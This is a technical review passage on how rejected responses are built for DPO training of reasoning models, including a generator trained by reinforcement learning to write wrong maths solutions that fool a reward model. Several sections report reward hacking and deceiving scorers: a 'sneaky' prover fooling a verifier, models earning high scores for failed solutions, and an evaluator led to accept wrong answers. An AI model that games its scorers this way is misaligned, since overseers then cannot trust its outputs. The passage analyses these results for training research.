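DPO made two of the three students worse than they had been after fine-tuning, one of them drastically. The researchers used the same training settings for DPO as for CPO, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap. The two losses also differ in more than the likelihood term. Even so, a developer who trains on whole written errors has good reason to include a likelihood term, as Kim, Yang and colleagues did.

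### Spoiled answers to visual puzzles

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus tests a very different kind of reasoning. (It shares the abbreviation ARC with the science questions but is otherwise unrelated.) Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Yang, Li and Wang (2026), in *DIARC*, trained models that output the answer grid directly, so they had no reasoning steps to edit. They spoiled the answer in three other ways:

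- They altered the correct grid, for instance by shifting it, thinning its shapes, deleting small regions or adding noise.
- They took the program that generates a puzzle's answers and reversed a common operation in it.
- They had GPT-5.4 rewrite the puzzle's rule into something close to its opposite.

In the shirt problem, altering the grid would be like changing 33 to 32, and reversing an operation would be like adding the discount instead of subtracting it.

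DPO on these pairs raised the accuracy of three fine-tuned models by an average of 2.5 points across six sets of puzzles. That figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers report the best of several kinds of spoiled grid for each model and puzzle set. When they fixed the kind in advance, the average gains were 1.7 to 2.0 points on the five sets where all the grid alterations applied. One of those sets has only about 46 puzzles, judging by its scores, and without it the average gains drop to between 0.8 and 1.3 points.

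The models also relied on other methods at test time, including extra training on each puzzle and a search over candidate answers. Without these methods, DPO raised accuracy on the original ARC puzzles by at most 0.25 points, or one puzzle in 400. With them, the models produced more correct candidates after DPO and picked them more reliably. The study didn't test the models' own wrong grids as rejected responses, so it shows that DPO with spoiled answers can improve on fine-tuning, but not that spoiled answers work better than sampled errors.

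GPT-5.4's edits gave slightly worse results with 200 edited puzzles than with 100 or 400. Yang, Li and Wang suggest that GPT-5.4 repeatedly made a few types of edit, which dominated the smaller datasets. If so, 100 puzzles should have given the worst results, but they were usually about as good as those with 400. Scores at 200 dipped by only two to four puzzles, so chance is the simpler explanation.

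### Ways a written error can mislead training

Sampled wrong solutions contain mistakes that some model made, whereas an invented error may be one that the student would never make. In the earlier example, the student gives 33 a probability of 0.90 and 32 a probability of 0.05. Suppose it gives a random number, such as 87, only 0.0001. A small DPO step of size ε raises the score of the chosen number and lowers that of the rejected one.

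| Rejected number | Change in the probability of 33 | Change in the probability of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | +0.135ε | −0.093ε |
| 87 | +0.090ε | −0.045ε |

Rejecting 87 still helps, because raising the score of 33 takes probability from every other number, including 32. That may be why random digits worked at all in *PORT*. But rejecting 87 does only half as much against the likely mistake as rejecting 32 would. The margin can also keep growing as 87 becomes less likely, with almost no effect on what the student writes.

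Prompting a model for plausible errors reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. People who listened to the recordings judged 77% of the wrong traces from Kim, Yang and colleagues to be believable mistakes. Pairs of annotators agreed only 66% of the time, little better than chance, so the true share is uncertain. Some researchers instead use reinforcement learning to train a model to write convincing errors.

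An edit can also leave the step correct. A model asked to swap two terms might turn "30 × 1.1 = 33" into "1.1 × 30 = 33", and DPO would then discourage a correct step. Xu, Yu and colleagues assume that almost any change to a number or symbol breaks a solution, and they don't check whether it has. In *PORT*, one rejected step written by a weaker model correctly stated that half of 48 clips is 24, so the researchers then randomised the digits. In the table questions, an automatic judge scored 3.8% of the supposedly wrong traces at least four out of five for correctness. An outcome check can catch such cases in a complete trace. A single edited step has no final answer to check, but a developer could have the student continue from it several times and discard the edit if most continuations still reach the correct answer.

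Even a real error can be easy to recognise from surface features. Models tend to announce mistakes they make on request, so RISE prompts them not to. Subtler signs are harder to prevent. The judge of the table questions gave the wrong traces an average of 3.4 out of 5 for coherence, against 4.7 for the correct ones, so a student could learn to tell them apart by fluency alone. A step like "25 + 98 = 12" in a problem about 48 clips is recognisable because its numbers appear nowhere in the question.

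When different models write the chosen and rejected responses, the responses also differ in style. Curci and colleagues found that student models use these differences as a shortcut and learn less about reasoning. But Singh, Su and Howard report better results when different models wrote the correct and wrong traces, which they attribute to the clearer contrast in style. Their CPO loss also trains directly on the correct traces, which may have limited the harm from style differences. RISE mostly avoids these differences because the student writes both the original step and the edit.

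The remaining risk comes from changing one step and leaving the rest alone, as in "25% of 40 is 10. 40 − 10 = 20. 30 × 1.1 = 33." The last step doesn't use the wrong result and reaches the right answer, so this solution would pass an outcome check. DPO would make the correct final step less likely in the rejected response while making the same step more likely in the chosen one. When Lahlou and colleagues kept the original later steps after each corrupted one, GSM8K accuracy fell from 58.30% to 57.01%. The drop is no larger than the standard error of one score, and fine-tuning on several steps at once also did slightly worse than fine-tuning on one, so the mismatch may explain only part of it. Ending the rejected response at the error, as RISE does, avoids the problem.

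Text that notices the error and repairs it can be useful in the chosen response. In a third of the pairs from Kim, Yang and colleagues, the rejected response was a wrong trace and the chosen response was the same trace followed by a correction. In the shirt example, both would begin by combining the percentages into 15% off, and the chosen one would go on to say that the tax applies to the reduced price and arrive at 33. The shared mistake cancels in the margin, so the pair contrasts stopping there with checking the work. If the likelihood term covers the whole response, however, it also trains the student to write the mistake. Replacing these pairs with more of the other kinds left the MMAU score almost unchanged but lowered MMAR from 63.7% to 62.2% and MMSU from 66.0% to 64.4%.

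## A model trained to write convincing wrong solutions

A model prompted to write errors gets no feedback on how convincing they are. Di and colleagues provided that feedback through reinforcement learning, training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to get maths problems wrong while still earning high scores from a reward model. They then used its solutions, which they call plausible negative samples, as rejected responses. Their experiments, published in February 2026, are unusual because they test sampled, judge-based and purpose-written rejected responses on the same student models.

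Earlier researchers had also trained models to deceive a scorer, but mainly to improve the scorer. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a "sneaky" prover to write wrong solutions to grade-school problems that a smaller verifier would accept, then retrained the verifier on those solutions. *SPC* (2025) starts from the same model as Di and colleagues did and trains it to replace correct steps with wrong ones, which a critic learns to catch.

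### The reversed reward

Reinforcement learning for maths normally rewards right answers. Di and colleagues reversed this. Their generator wrote eight solutions to each problem, and GRPO compared each solution's reward with the group's average. The reward has three cases:

```
valid format, wrong answer:   1 + 0.5 · reward-model score + 0.5 · reasoning score
valid format, right answer:   0.5 · reasoning score
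invalid format:               −1
```

Both scores range from 0 to 1, so a complete wrong solution gets between 1 and 2, and a complete correct one gets at most 0.5. The table applies the formula to the shirt problem using invented scores.

| Final answer | Reward-model score | Reasoning score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 (right) | not used | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 34 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 1.89 |
| 32 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 1.74 |
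| 16.50 | 0.07 | 0.67 | 1.37 |
| None | not used | not used | −1 |

The average reward is 0.90, so GRPO makes all three wrong answers more likely, even the crude 16.50, and the other two solutions less likely. Once the generator nearly always writes complete wrong solutions, GRPO compares them only with each other. The average reward for those three is 1.67, and the crude solution's reward is below that, so training starts to favour the convincing solutions over it.

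The format condition prevents the generator from succeeding just by leaving the answer out. Di and colleagues require each response to have exactly one marked thinking section, with text inside and after it, and a non-empty box with the final answer after the thinking. A judge must also find actual calculations in the response, not just a plan.

Other researchers have found similar loopholes. The generator in *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) was meant to learn to write false answers that a detector would miss, but it started producing meaningless replies and refusals, which a penalty then stopped. In *ScalePRM* (2025), models trained against a learned scorer without format rules earned perfect scores for failed solutions.

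Right answers earn a small reward for good reasoning. Even when all eight solutions to an easy problem are right, the better-written ones get higher reasoning scores. This helps preserve the quality of the generator's writing while giving it little incentive to answer correctly.

The reward-model score measures how convincing a wrong solution is. Di and colleagues trained the reward model from Qwen3-4B on pairs of right and wrong solutions, using this loss, where r⁺ and r⁻ are the scores of the right and wrong solution:

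```
loss = −log σ( r⁺ − r⁻ ) + λ · ( r⁺ + r⁻ )²
```

The first term depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to both wouldn't change it. The second term keeps each pair of scores centred on zero, which puts scores for different problems on a common scale. Di and colleagues then limited the scores to between −3.5 and 3.5, rounded each to the nearest of 11 values, and rescaled the result to between 0 and 1.

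The rounding is meant to stop the generator from exploiting tiny differences in score. In its usual form, GRPO divides each reward's distance from the average by the group's standard deviation. If eight wrong solutions score between 3.01 and 3.08, the division can turn these meaningless differences into a full-strength training signal. Rounding gives all eight the same score.

A judge produces the reasoning score by grading four qualities from zero to three: whether the steps are relevant, whether they support the conclusion, whether the response follows instructions, and whether it avoids repetition and needless switching between languages. The judge doesn't grade correctness, so a consistent argument for a wrong answer can earn full marks.

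After 200 training steps, the generator supplied the rejected responses, and the student's own correct solutions were the chosen ones. This approach loses much of DPO's saving in compute, because developers must first train a reward model and run reinforcement learning (on 32 GPUs in this case). However, one generator supplied rejected responses for all three students.

### Removing parts of the reward

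Di and colleagues also trained generators with one part of the reward missing. They used each generator's solutions for DPO on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this time without first training the student with reinforcement learning. The maths column averages five benchmarks, and the last column averages ARC (the science questions) and GPQA.

| Reward used to train the generator | Maths | ARC and GPQA |
|---|---|---|
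| No DPO | 33.28 | 57.93 |
| Full reward | 34.53 | 61.83 |
| Without the wrong-answer condition | 26.99 | 49.76 |
| Without the format condition | 31.54 | 55.65 |
| Without the reward-model score | 32.32 | 59.42 |
| With the reward-model score unrounded | 32.34 | 59.44 |

Removing the wrong-answer condition did the most damage, leaving maths accuracy 6.3 points below its level before DPO. Without the condition, the generator could write correct solutions, which DPO would have trained the student to avoid.

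The row without the reward-model score is the best test of whether plausibility matters. That generator still had to write complete wrong solutions with reasoning that satisfied a judge, so its training differed from the full version's only in lacking the reward-model score. Rejected responses from the full version gave better results on all five maths benchmarks, by an average of 2.2 points. The difference shrinks to 1.5 points if every problem, rather than every benchmark, is weighted equally. Each result comes from a single training run, so the evidence is encouraging but not strong.

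Using the reward-model score without rounding it was about as bad as omitting it, which fits the explanation that the generator had exploited the score. The paper also states that removing the reasoning score caused a similar loss, but its table doesn't include that result.

Only the full reward raised the maths average above its starting point, but MATH-500 still fell from 75.0 to 74.6, and much of the gain came from the two small AIME tests. Across all seven benchmarks, DPO with the plausible responses gained 2.0 points, compared with 4.7 for ordinary reinforcement learning on the same model.

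### Sampled, judge-based and plausible responses compared

For the main comparison, Di and colleagues trained three students with GRPO, then applied DPO with rejected responses from three sources: ordinary rejection sampling, a generator trained with a judge's assessment of quality, and the generator trained with the full reward. As a further baseline, they fine-tuned the students only on wrong traces.

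The paper divides the sum of seven benchmark scores by eight, so its averages are too low. The averages below are the sums divided by seven. The correction doesn't change the ranking.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruction-tuned model | 40.3 | 33.1 | 22.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 45.1 | 36.7 | 28.0 |
| … then fine-tuning on wrong traces | 43.3 | 36.4 | 26.8 |
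| … then DPO, sampled | 44.4 | 32.3 | 27.4 |
| … then DPO, judge-based | 44.2 | 36.6 | 25.7 |
| … then DPO, plausible | 45.6 | 37.4 | 28.3 |

DPO with plausible responses has the highest average for every student, and no other method improves on reinforcement learning alone for any of them. But the gains over reinforcement learning are only 0.5, 0.6 and 0.3 points.

The abstract reports a much larger average improvement, 2.03% over models trained by reinforcement learning. This matches the difference between two of the printed averages for the 7B model, 39.89 and 37.86, but 37.86 is the average for the model fine-tuned on wrong traces after reinforcement learning. The printed average for reinforcement learning alone is 39.43.

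The evidence is stronger when the plausible responses are compared with the other two sources. They gave higher scores than sampled responses in 18 of 21 combinations of student and benchmark, and higher scores than judge-based responses also in 18. They gave higher scores than reinforcement learning alone in 14 of the 21.

### Where the gain over reinforcement learning comes from

The largest maths gain was on the 2024 AIME, where the 7B student rose from 11.00% to 14.67%. Di and colleagues sampled ten answers to each of 30 problems, so the student went from 33 to 44 correct answers out of 300. Going from never solving one problem to always solving it would account for ten of the 11 extra correct answers.

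AIME scores rose for all three students in both years, from a combined 104 correct answers to 132 out of 1,800. This is the best evidence that the method adds something to reinforcement learning. But AMC scores fell for all three students.

The 7B student also lost ground on three of its seven benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Reinforcement learning | Then DPO, plausible |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 77.40 | 77.80 |
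| AIME 2024 | 11.00 | 14.67 |
| AIME 2025 | 8.33 | 9.67 |
| Olympiad | 42.67 | 40.89 |
| AMC | 50.48 | 49.28 |
| ARC | 85.67 | 90.44 |
| GPQA | 39.90 | 36.36 |

The rise on ARC, a large test, is too big to be sampling noise. But the student's average on the other tests falls from 38.3 to 38.1. The other two students also didn't show the same gain on ARC. Their scores changed by +0.4 and −0.8 points.

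Averaging benchmark scores gives 30 AIME problems as much weight as hundreds of Olympiad problems. The next table weights every maths problem equally, using the test sizes that fit the reported scores: 500 problems for MATH-500, 675 for Olympiad, 83 for AMC and 30 for each AIME.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 54.8 | 45.2 | 29.0 |
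| … then DPO, sampled | 54.1 | 41.1 | 28.8 |
| … then DPO, judge-based | 53.5 | 44.5 | 29.4 |
| … then DPO, plausible | 54.1 | 45.0 | 29.8 |

By this count, the plausible responses didn't improve on reinforcement learning for either Qwen model, and they tied with sampled responses for the larger one. Each figure has a standard error of a little over one point. The only clear difference is that sampled responses did poorly on the 3B student.

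### Signs that training damaged some students

With sampled rejected responses, both the 3B student and the Llama student scored 21.2% on GPQA, down from 32.3% and 30.8%. The questions have four options, so guessing would give 25%. If the rejected responses had merely been too easy, the students should have learned little from them rather than dropping to the level of guessing. The 3B student's MATH-500 score also fell to 63.4%, below the 65.8% it had before reinforcement learning.

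Llama's ranking depends on this one GPQA result. Without GPQA, sampled responses have the highest average, at 28.5, compared with 27.8 for plausible responses and 27.6 for reinforcement learning alone. Llama's ARC score also varied widely, from 59.3% with judge-based responses to 78.5% with sampled ones. Such large differences on science questions after training on maths may depend more on whether the student still puts a readable answer in the box than on its knowledge of science.

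The learning rate is a possible cause. Di and colleagues used 10⁻⁵ for DPO, 20 times the 5 × 10⁻⁷ that Cai and colleagues used in their programming experiments. Both groups used a form of the Adam optimiser, which makes the size of each update depend mostly on the learning rate. Di and colleagues probably averaged each update over only 16 pairs, compared with Cai and colleagues' 256, since they list one pair per GPU on 16 GPUs and mention no gradient accumulation. They don't give β, so it is hard to judge how strongly the reference model restrained the students.

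A high learning rate may not affect every dataset equally. When both responses come from the student, their gradients are more likely to be similar, which raises the risk of likelihood displacement. The comparison may therefore partly reflect which rejected responses are least harmed by these settings. Tuning the learning rate separately for each source would have made the test fairer.

### What else differed between the sources

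The plausible responses differ from the sampled ones in their source as well as in how convincing they are. For the Llama student, every plausible response came from a Qwen model. Even for the 7B student, the generator had been trained differently from the student. The advantage could therefore come partly from using another model's mistakes, as it did for Cai and colleagues.

The two datasets may also cover different problems. A separate generator supplies the errors in the plausible pairs, so these can include problems that the student always solves, which the sampled pairs can't. The paper doesn't report how many pairs each dataset had.

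Wrong answers sampled from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before its reversed training would have been a useful control. Another would have been further fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone, which Cai and colleagues included in their experiments.

The judge-based source was a generator trained with judge scores, so its results compare two ways of training a generator. They don't show how well a judge would filter sampled solutions. The judge used in training may also have been weak.

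Finally, in each dataset of plausible pairs, the student wrote all the responses on one side and the generator wrote all those on the other. Curci and colleagues trained a formatting classifier that could often tell two OLMo models apart even though their responses were about equally long. Matching the length and layout of the responses may therefore not be enough to hide which model wrote them. Di and colleagues could have tested this by training a similar simple classifier on their pairs.

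### How close the wrong solutions are to right ones

Di and colleagues describe the plausible responses as nearly indistinguishable from correct solutions. Their main evidence is the reward model's scores for correct solutions, plausible responses and sampled wrong solutions. They measured the Wasserstein distance between the groups' scores, which is the average amount by which one set of scores would have to shift to match another. The distance from the correct solutions was 1.12 for plausible responses and 3.70 for sampled wrong solutions, on a scale where most scores lie between −3.5 and 3.5.

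This shows that the generator learned what it was rewarded for, but it isn't independent evidence that the wrong solutions are subtle, because the same reward model supplied the training signal. The measure also compares whole groups of solutions. A wrong solution can score the same as a correct one without sharing any of its steps or wording, so the distance doesn't show that the two are close in the way that matters for likelihood displacement.

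The second piece of evidence is an error analysis in which Doubao-Seed-1.6, a model, assigned each wrong solution to one error category. Sampled solutions mostly contained logical errors, such as faulty inferences or false premises. Plausible ones mostly contained knowledge errors, such as a false fact or a misapplied theorem in an otherwise coherent argument. Di and colleagues argue that knowledge errors are harder to detect because the structure of the argument stays intact.

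The boundary between these categories is unclear. In the shirt solution that ends in 34, the claim that shops charge tax on the list price could be a factual error, which counts as knowledge, or a premise error, which counts as logic. The labelling model's instructions give a false assumption about how bicycles are identified as an example of a premise error, but it could just as well be a factual error.

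If the categories are roughly right, training against false theorems may target mistakes that are less common in the student model's own solutions. The errors sampled from ordinary attempts to answer correctly were mostly errors of logic. This training could still help, but the paper doesn't measure whether the students made fewer knowledge errors afterwards.

### When a wrong solution outscores a right one

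In the example Di and colleagues use to introduce their method, the reward model scores the plausible wrong solution slightly higher than the right one. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the right solution has only a 47% chance of being better than the plausible one, compared with 99.8% against the ordinary wrong sample. The high score shows that the reward model is mistaken about the plausible solution, but not why.

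A wrong solution may score well with the reward model because its error is subtle, or because it has features the model associates with right answers, such as a certain layout or a confident tone, even though the error is obvious. The reversed reward is the same in both cases, but a student would presumably learn more about reasoning from the subtle error.

Kirchner and colleagues' results suggest that the second case is common at first. In their early rounds, the sneaky solutions often contained several obvious mistakes, yet the verifier came to score them as high as correct solutions or higher. The flaws became subtler in later rounds, after the researchers had retrained the verifier on earlier sneaky solutions. GPT-4 graded each part of the sneaky solutions, and the average grade rose over the rounds while the grade for the worst part stayed low, as one would expect from an isolated flaw.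 People checking solutions under a time limit also caught fewer errors in later rounds, although this was a pilot study with design flaws.

Di and colleagues trained their reward model once and kept it fixed, which resembles the first of those rounds. Their plausible solutions may therefore be less subtle than the scores suggest. They could have tested this with human graders or with a reward model not used to train the generator.

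The form of the reward may also matter. Kirchner and colleagues tried one much like the reversed reward, in which a sneaky solution received the verifier's score if it was wrong and a fixed penalty if it was right. This gave worse results than a reward that also penalised every solution with a below-average score, regardless of its answer. The second reward would penalise the shirt solution ending in 16.50 for being unconvincing, whereas Di and colleagues' reward always ranks it above the right answer.

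Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the first reward led right and wrong solutions to develop recognisably different styles, though they acknowledge they may not have tuned that reward well. If the plausible responses have a recognisable style, a student could learn to avoid that style without learning to avoid the errors.

Training against a fixed scorer is riskier without an outcome check. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model learned to make its evaluator accept wrong solutions, and accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. Including the true answer in the evaluator's instructions for 1% of prompts prevented the collapse. Di and colleagues check every answer, so their reward model can't cause a right solution to be treated as wrong and can only favour the wrong kind of mistake.

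Developers can also use high-scoring wrong solutions to improve the scorer. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) alternately trained a generator that altered correct steps and a reward model that graded individual steps. The generator received a reward of 1 for a wrong step that the reward model accepted, 0 for a wrong step that it caught, and −1 for a step that was still correct. Half of the reward model's training data came from current and earlier versions of the generator, so it continued to train on older types of error as well as new ones.

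Juneja and colleagues then used the reward model to guide other models' solutions and reported an average gain of 3.4 points over the strongest comparable step grader. Plain averages of their five maths benchmarks give smaller gains, between 1.8 and 2.9 points for the four guided models. A generator trained this way might also supply subtler rejected responses for DPO, but they did not test that.

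### Evidence from other studies

No other group appears to have published a replication of Di and colleagues' comparison or a reply to it. The closest support comes from *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (Hamdan and Yuret, 2025), which Di and colleagues cite as motivation. Hamdan and Yuret trained one part of a model on correct answers and another on false ones, and varied the kind of false answer. Every kind helped, even irrelevant text, but plausible near misses helped most. Because they trained the two parts separately and combined them only when the model answered, the result may not carry over to DPO, where both responses change the same parameters in a single update.

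*Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal*, a medical study from October 2026, tested the opposite kind of rejected response, using incorrect options chosen at random from multiple-choice exam questions. Qwen2.5-7B scored 63% after DPO, compared with 77% after supervised fine-tuning, and Phi-3-mini scored 60% compared with 68%. Llama-3.2-3B, the weakest of the three after fine-tuning, did better with DPO, at 64% compared with 57%. The paper attributes the two poor results to random options being too easy for models that already know the subject. But it didn't test more plausible options, so the problem may be the DPO training itself.

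## What makes a rejected response hard, and whether harder is better

Papers that recommend "hard" rejected responses mean wrong solutions that are close to correct ones, but they measure closeness in at least five ways.

- **Edit distance** counts the changes needed to turn the rejected response into the chosen one. Fewer changes make it harder.
- **Reward-model score** makes a wrong solution hard if it scores about as high as a correct one.
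- **Likelihood under the reference model** makes it hard if the model could easily have written it. Researchers usually average the log-probability per token so that length doesn't decide the result.
- **Judged quality gap** makes it hard if a judge gives the two responses similar grades.
- **Closeness of the final answer** compares only the results. In a multiple-choice question, a close answer is one that a careless student might pick.

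The table ranks the four wrong shirt solutions by each measure, where 1 is the hardest. The first and last rows follow from the text of the solutions. The other three rows are plausible guesses for a student that normally gets the discount right. The fourth row uses the five grading criteria from *Decomposing the Delta*.

| Measure | 32 | 34 | 16.50 | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit distance | 1 (1 word) | 4 (15 words) | 3 (8 words) | 2 (5 words) |
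| Reward-model score | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Likelihood per token | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Judged quality gap | 2 (tie) | 4 | 2 (tie) | 1 |
| Final answer | 1 (tie) | 1 (tie) | 3 | 4 |

The solution ending in 34 is the hardest by reward-model score because its invented tax rule sounds reasonable, and the easiest by edit distance because the rule adds many words. The unfinished solution is the hardest by likelihood because each word is a likely next word, but a reward model would probably rank it last. Two papers that both recommend hard rejected responses could therefore select opposite ones from this list.

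### Where in the reward distribution to reject

The most systematic comparison within one pool of responses comes from chat training. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, sampled 200 responses to each prompt and calculated the mean μ and standard deviation σ of their reward-model scores. They kept seven responses per prompt: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, and those nearest to μ, μ ± σ and μ ± 2σ. They built a dataset from each of the 21 possible pairings and trained four starting models on each dataset.

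They repeated part of the experiment with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 400 samples per prompt. The table shows how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers to a baseline's on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 questions, after a correction for answer length. Before DPO, the figure was 23.8%.

| Rejected response | Chosen: highest score | Chosen: μ + 2σ |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 42.0 | 39.4 |
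| μ − 2σ | 49.1 | 50.7 |
| μ − σ | 48.3 | 48.4 |
| μ | 48.2 | 46.8 |
| μ + σ | 42.3 | 35.2 |
| μ + 2σ | 28.4 | |

Both extremes did badly. Xiao and colleagues recommend rejecting at μ − 2σ, which is roughly the fifth-worst of 200 samples. But a win rate near 50% on 805 questions has a standard error of up to 1.8 points, so the three middle positions in the first column are statistically indistinguishable. The results support avoiding the extremes more clearly than choosing any exact position.

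They also explain why worst-of-N, which pairs the best and worst samples, can stop working as N grows. If scores follow a normal distribution, the lowest one moves steadily away from the mean:

```
expected lowest score ≈ μ − σ · √( 2 · log N )
```

This approximation overstates the distance when N is small, so the middle column below uses more exact values.

| N | Expected lowest score | Win rate after DPO |
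|---|---|---|
| 5 | μ − 1.2σ | 45.2 |
| 20 | μ − 1.9σ | 46.9 |
| 60 | μ − 2.3σ | 43.0 |
| 400 | μ − 3.0σ | 42.0 |

Xiao and colleagues argue that a very wide gap in reward score saturates the DPO loss, so that training overfits to outliers. Their derivation skips a step by putting reward-model scores directly into the loss. The DPO weight depends on the margin, which starts at 0 for every pair, whatever its reward-model scores. Their training curves still support the conclusion, because pairing the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses gave the lowest loss but not the best model. Rejecting the worst of 400 samples should also help little, because the model writes something that bad only about once in 400 attempts, and making it less likely hardly changes the model's normal behaviour.

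Their solution is to keep choosing the best of all N samples but to reject the worst of only five. Win rates then mostly kept improving as N rose to 200.

It is less clear how much of this applies to reasoning. The models trained with this rule scored between 75.2% and 77.3% on GSM8K, compared with 75.1% before DPO, and most of those differences are within the noise. A small reward gap is also riskier in chat, where the ranking depends entirely on the reward model and a close pair can easily be ranked backwards. In mathematics the outcome check determines which response is correct, so the poor results at μ + σ don't show that near misses make bad rejected responses. The warning about extreme samples is more likely to apply. The lowest-scoring of several hundred wrong solutions may well be truncated or nonsensical, but developers who sample four or eight will get such outliers less often.

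### Near-correct and clearly invalid reasoning

Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization*, compared near misses with cruder errors in mathematics. Their method isn't DPO and doesn't use pairs. It gives each response y its own target:

```
loss = [ log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) − r / β + log Z(x) ]²
```

The reward r is 1 for a right answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer that the checker can read, and 0 if the checker can't find an answer. Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over 24 samples from the reference model. The paper sets β to 0.2, so if the reference model solves a problem half the time and its failures all earn 0, log Z is about 4.3. The loss then aims to raise the log-probability of a correct response by 0.7 and lower that of a response with a reward of 0 by 4.3, which makes the latter about 75 times less likely. If it falls further, the loss pushes it back up.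 DPO doesn't limit the fall. It can also let a correct response become less likely, whereas this loss penalises that.

The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B on 16,254 problems. Each problem came with two correct traces and one wrong trace from a 32-billion-parameter teacher, and the researchers varied the wrong one. Manual review separated near-correct traces, which had a localised error in a largely valid solution, from clearly invalid ones, whose reasoning was unsupported or incoherent. The table shows average scores across four maths benchmarks.

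| Wrong trace added | avg@32 | pass@32 (solved at least once) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.2 | 66.7 |
| No readable answer | 43.2 | 66.6 |
| Readable wrong answer | 44.8 | 68.9 |
| Clearly invalid reasoning | 42.6 | 62.7 |
| Near-correct reasoning | 45.2 | 70.6 |

Using near-correct traces as rejected responses improved results on all four benchmarks, while using clearly invalid ones worsened them. Traces without a readable answer, like the unfinished shirt solution, made almost no difference.

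Each row comes from a single training run with one random seed. The paper's main experiments used five seeds, but their reported spread gives little idea of how much a second seed would change the comparison. On the 2025 AIME, the standard deviation of avg@32 was about 0.05 points, or half of one answer out of 960, and random sampling of the answers alone should cause more variation than that. Most of the eight-point gap in pass@32 between near-correct and invalid traces comes from nine problems on the two smallest tests.

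The effect is also surprisingly large for such a small change to the data. Each problem had dozens of the student's own samples, so the added trace was one of 27 responses at the start and one of 43 by the end.

In a separate experiment, Cheng and colleagues applied DPO to the teacher's right and wrong traces and got an average of 37.0, compared with 36.8 for fine-tuning on the right ones. They used only their own loss to compare near-correct and invalid traces, so that comparison doesn't show that DPO would benefit in the same way.

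### Near misses in multiple-choice questions

*How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* varied closeness in a simpler setting. Hamdan and Yuret trained one adapter (a small set of added weights) for Mistral-7B on right answers to the ARC science questions and another on wrong ones. To answer a test question, the combined system picked the option with the highest score:

```
score = log-probability from the "right" adapter − log-probability from the "wrong" adapter
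```

The adapter trained on right answers reached 66.3% accuracy alone. Adding one trained on wrong options from the same questions raised this to 81.2%. When the wrong answers came from an unrelated test about everyday activities, accuracy was only about 70%. For a question about chemical compounds, a wrong option from the same question might be a near miss like "salt water", while an answer from the unrelated test might be "is playing the piano".

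The two adapters have separate parameters, so this design avoids likelihood displacement, the main risk of near misses in DPO. The test also favours near misses, because the system has to separate a right option from plausible wrong ones, which is close to what the second adapter trained on. A model that writes its own solutions has to avoid the mistakes it would make itself, which may be quite different from an examiner's wrong options.

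### Possible reasons for the conflict

Near misses did best in the experiments of Di and colleagues and in the hard-negative study from NYU Shanghai. However, Cai and colleagues found that less likely responses worked better, and *Decomposing the Delta* recommends pairs with a large gap in judged quality.

The studies disagree partly because they used different kinds of easy response. Cheng and colleagues' easy traces were incoherent, and the NYU Shanghai team's random pool still contained empty and nonsensical ones. In the likelihood experiment by Cai and colleagues, the easier responses were real programs that passed as many unit tests as the harder ones. All three results are compatible with a preference for realistic wrong solutions over nonsense. The same programming experiments also suggest that a response can be too unlikely to be useful, because gibberish added almost nothing for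 the three larger students. No study in mathematics has followed a single measure across the range from nonsense to near misses, so the best point on that range is unknown.

A second explanation is that a solution can convince a scorer without being likely under the reference model. In programming, the evidence on likelihood is fairly consistent. Across the five to eight sources that Cai and colleagues tested for each student, the correlation between a source's average likelihood and the student's later accuracy ranged from −0.75 to −0.97. Di and colleagues report reward-model scores but no likelihoods. But a separately trained generator wrote their convincing solutions, so the students may have given these low probability. If so, both results favour errors that the student would seldom write, and they do not conflict. This explanation is plausible but untested. Di and colleagues could easily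 test it by calculating the likelihoods, then comparing high-scoring and low-scoring errors that are equally likely.

The starting models also differ. Cai and colleagues' students had just learned to imitate a teacher, while most of Di and colleagues' had been through reinforcement learning. But convincing errors can help without reinforcement learning. When Di and colleagues skipped it, rewarding plausibility still gave better rejected responses, and the NYU Shanghai team's hard negatives beat random pairs for all three of their starting models. The starting model probably matters more for how much a student gains from its own errors, since heavily fine-tuned students gained very little from them in earlier comparisons. No experiment has compared easy and hard errors on both a teacher-trained student and one trained by reinforcement learning.

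### Who wrote the chosen response

In Di and colleagues' experiments the chosen responses came from the student, and in Cai and colleagues' they came from a teacher. A little algebra shows why this could matter. A model's probabilities always sum to one, so the gradients of its own samples average to zero at the start of training. Cai and colleagues use this fact in their analysis. Splitting the samples into right and wrong ones, for a problem that the model solves with probability p, gives:

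```
p · ( average g of right samples ) + (1 − p) · ( average g of wrong samples ) = 0

− ( average g of wrong samples ) = p / (1 − p) · ( average g of right samples )
```

On average, making the model's own wrong solutions less likely pushes it in the same direction as making its own right solutions more likely. If the chosen responses are also its own, random wrong samples strengthen the first update for that problem but don't change its direction. If a teacher wrote the chosen responses, the student's errors also push it towards its own way of solving the problem, which may conflict with the teacher's. Errors from another model can push it in a new direction. The result for the model's own wrong solutions is exact only for the first step, with random pairs and samples drawn at a temperature of 1.

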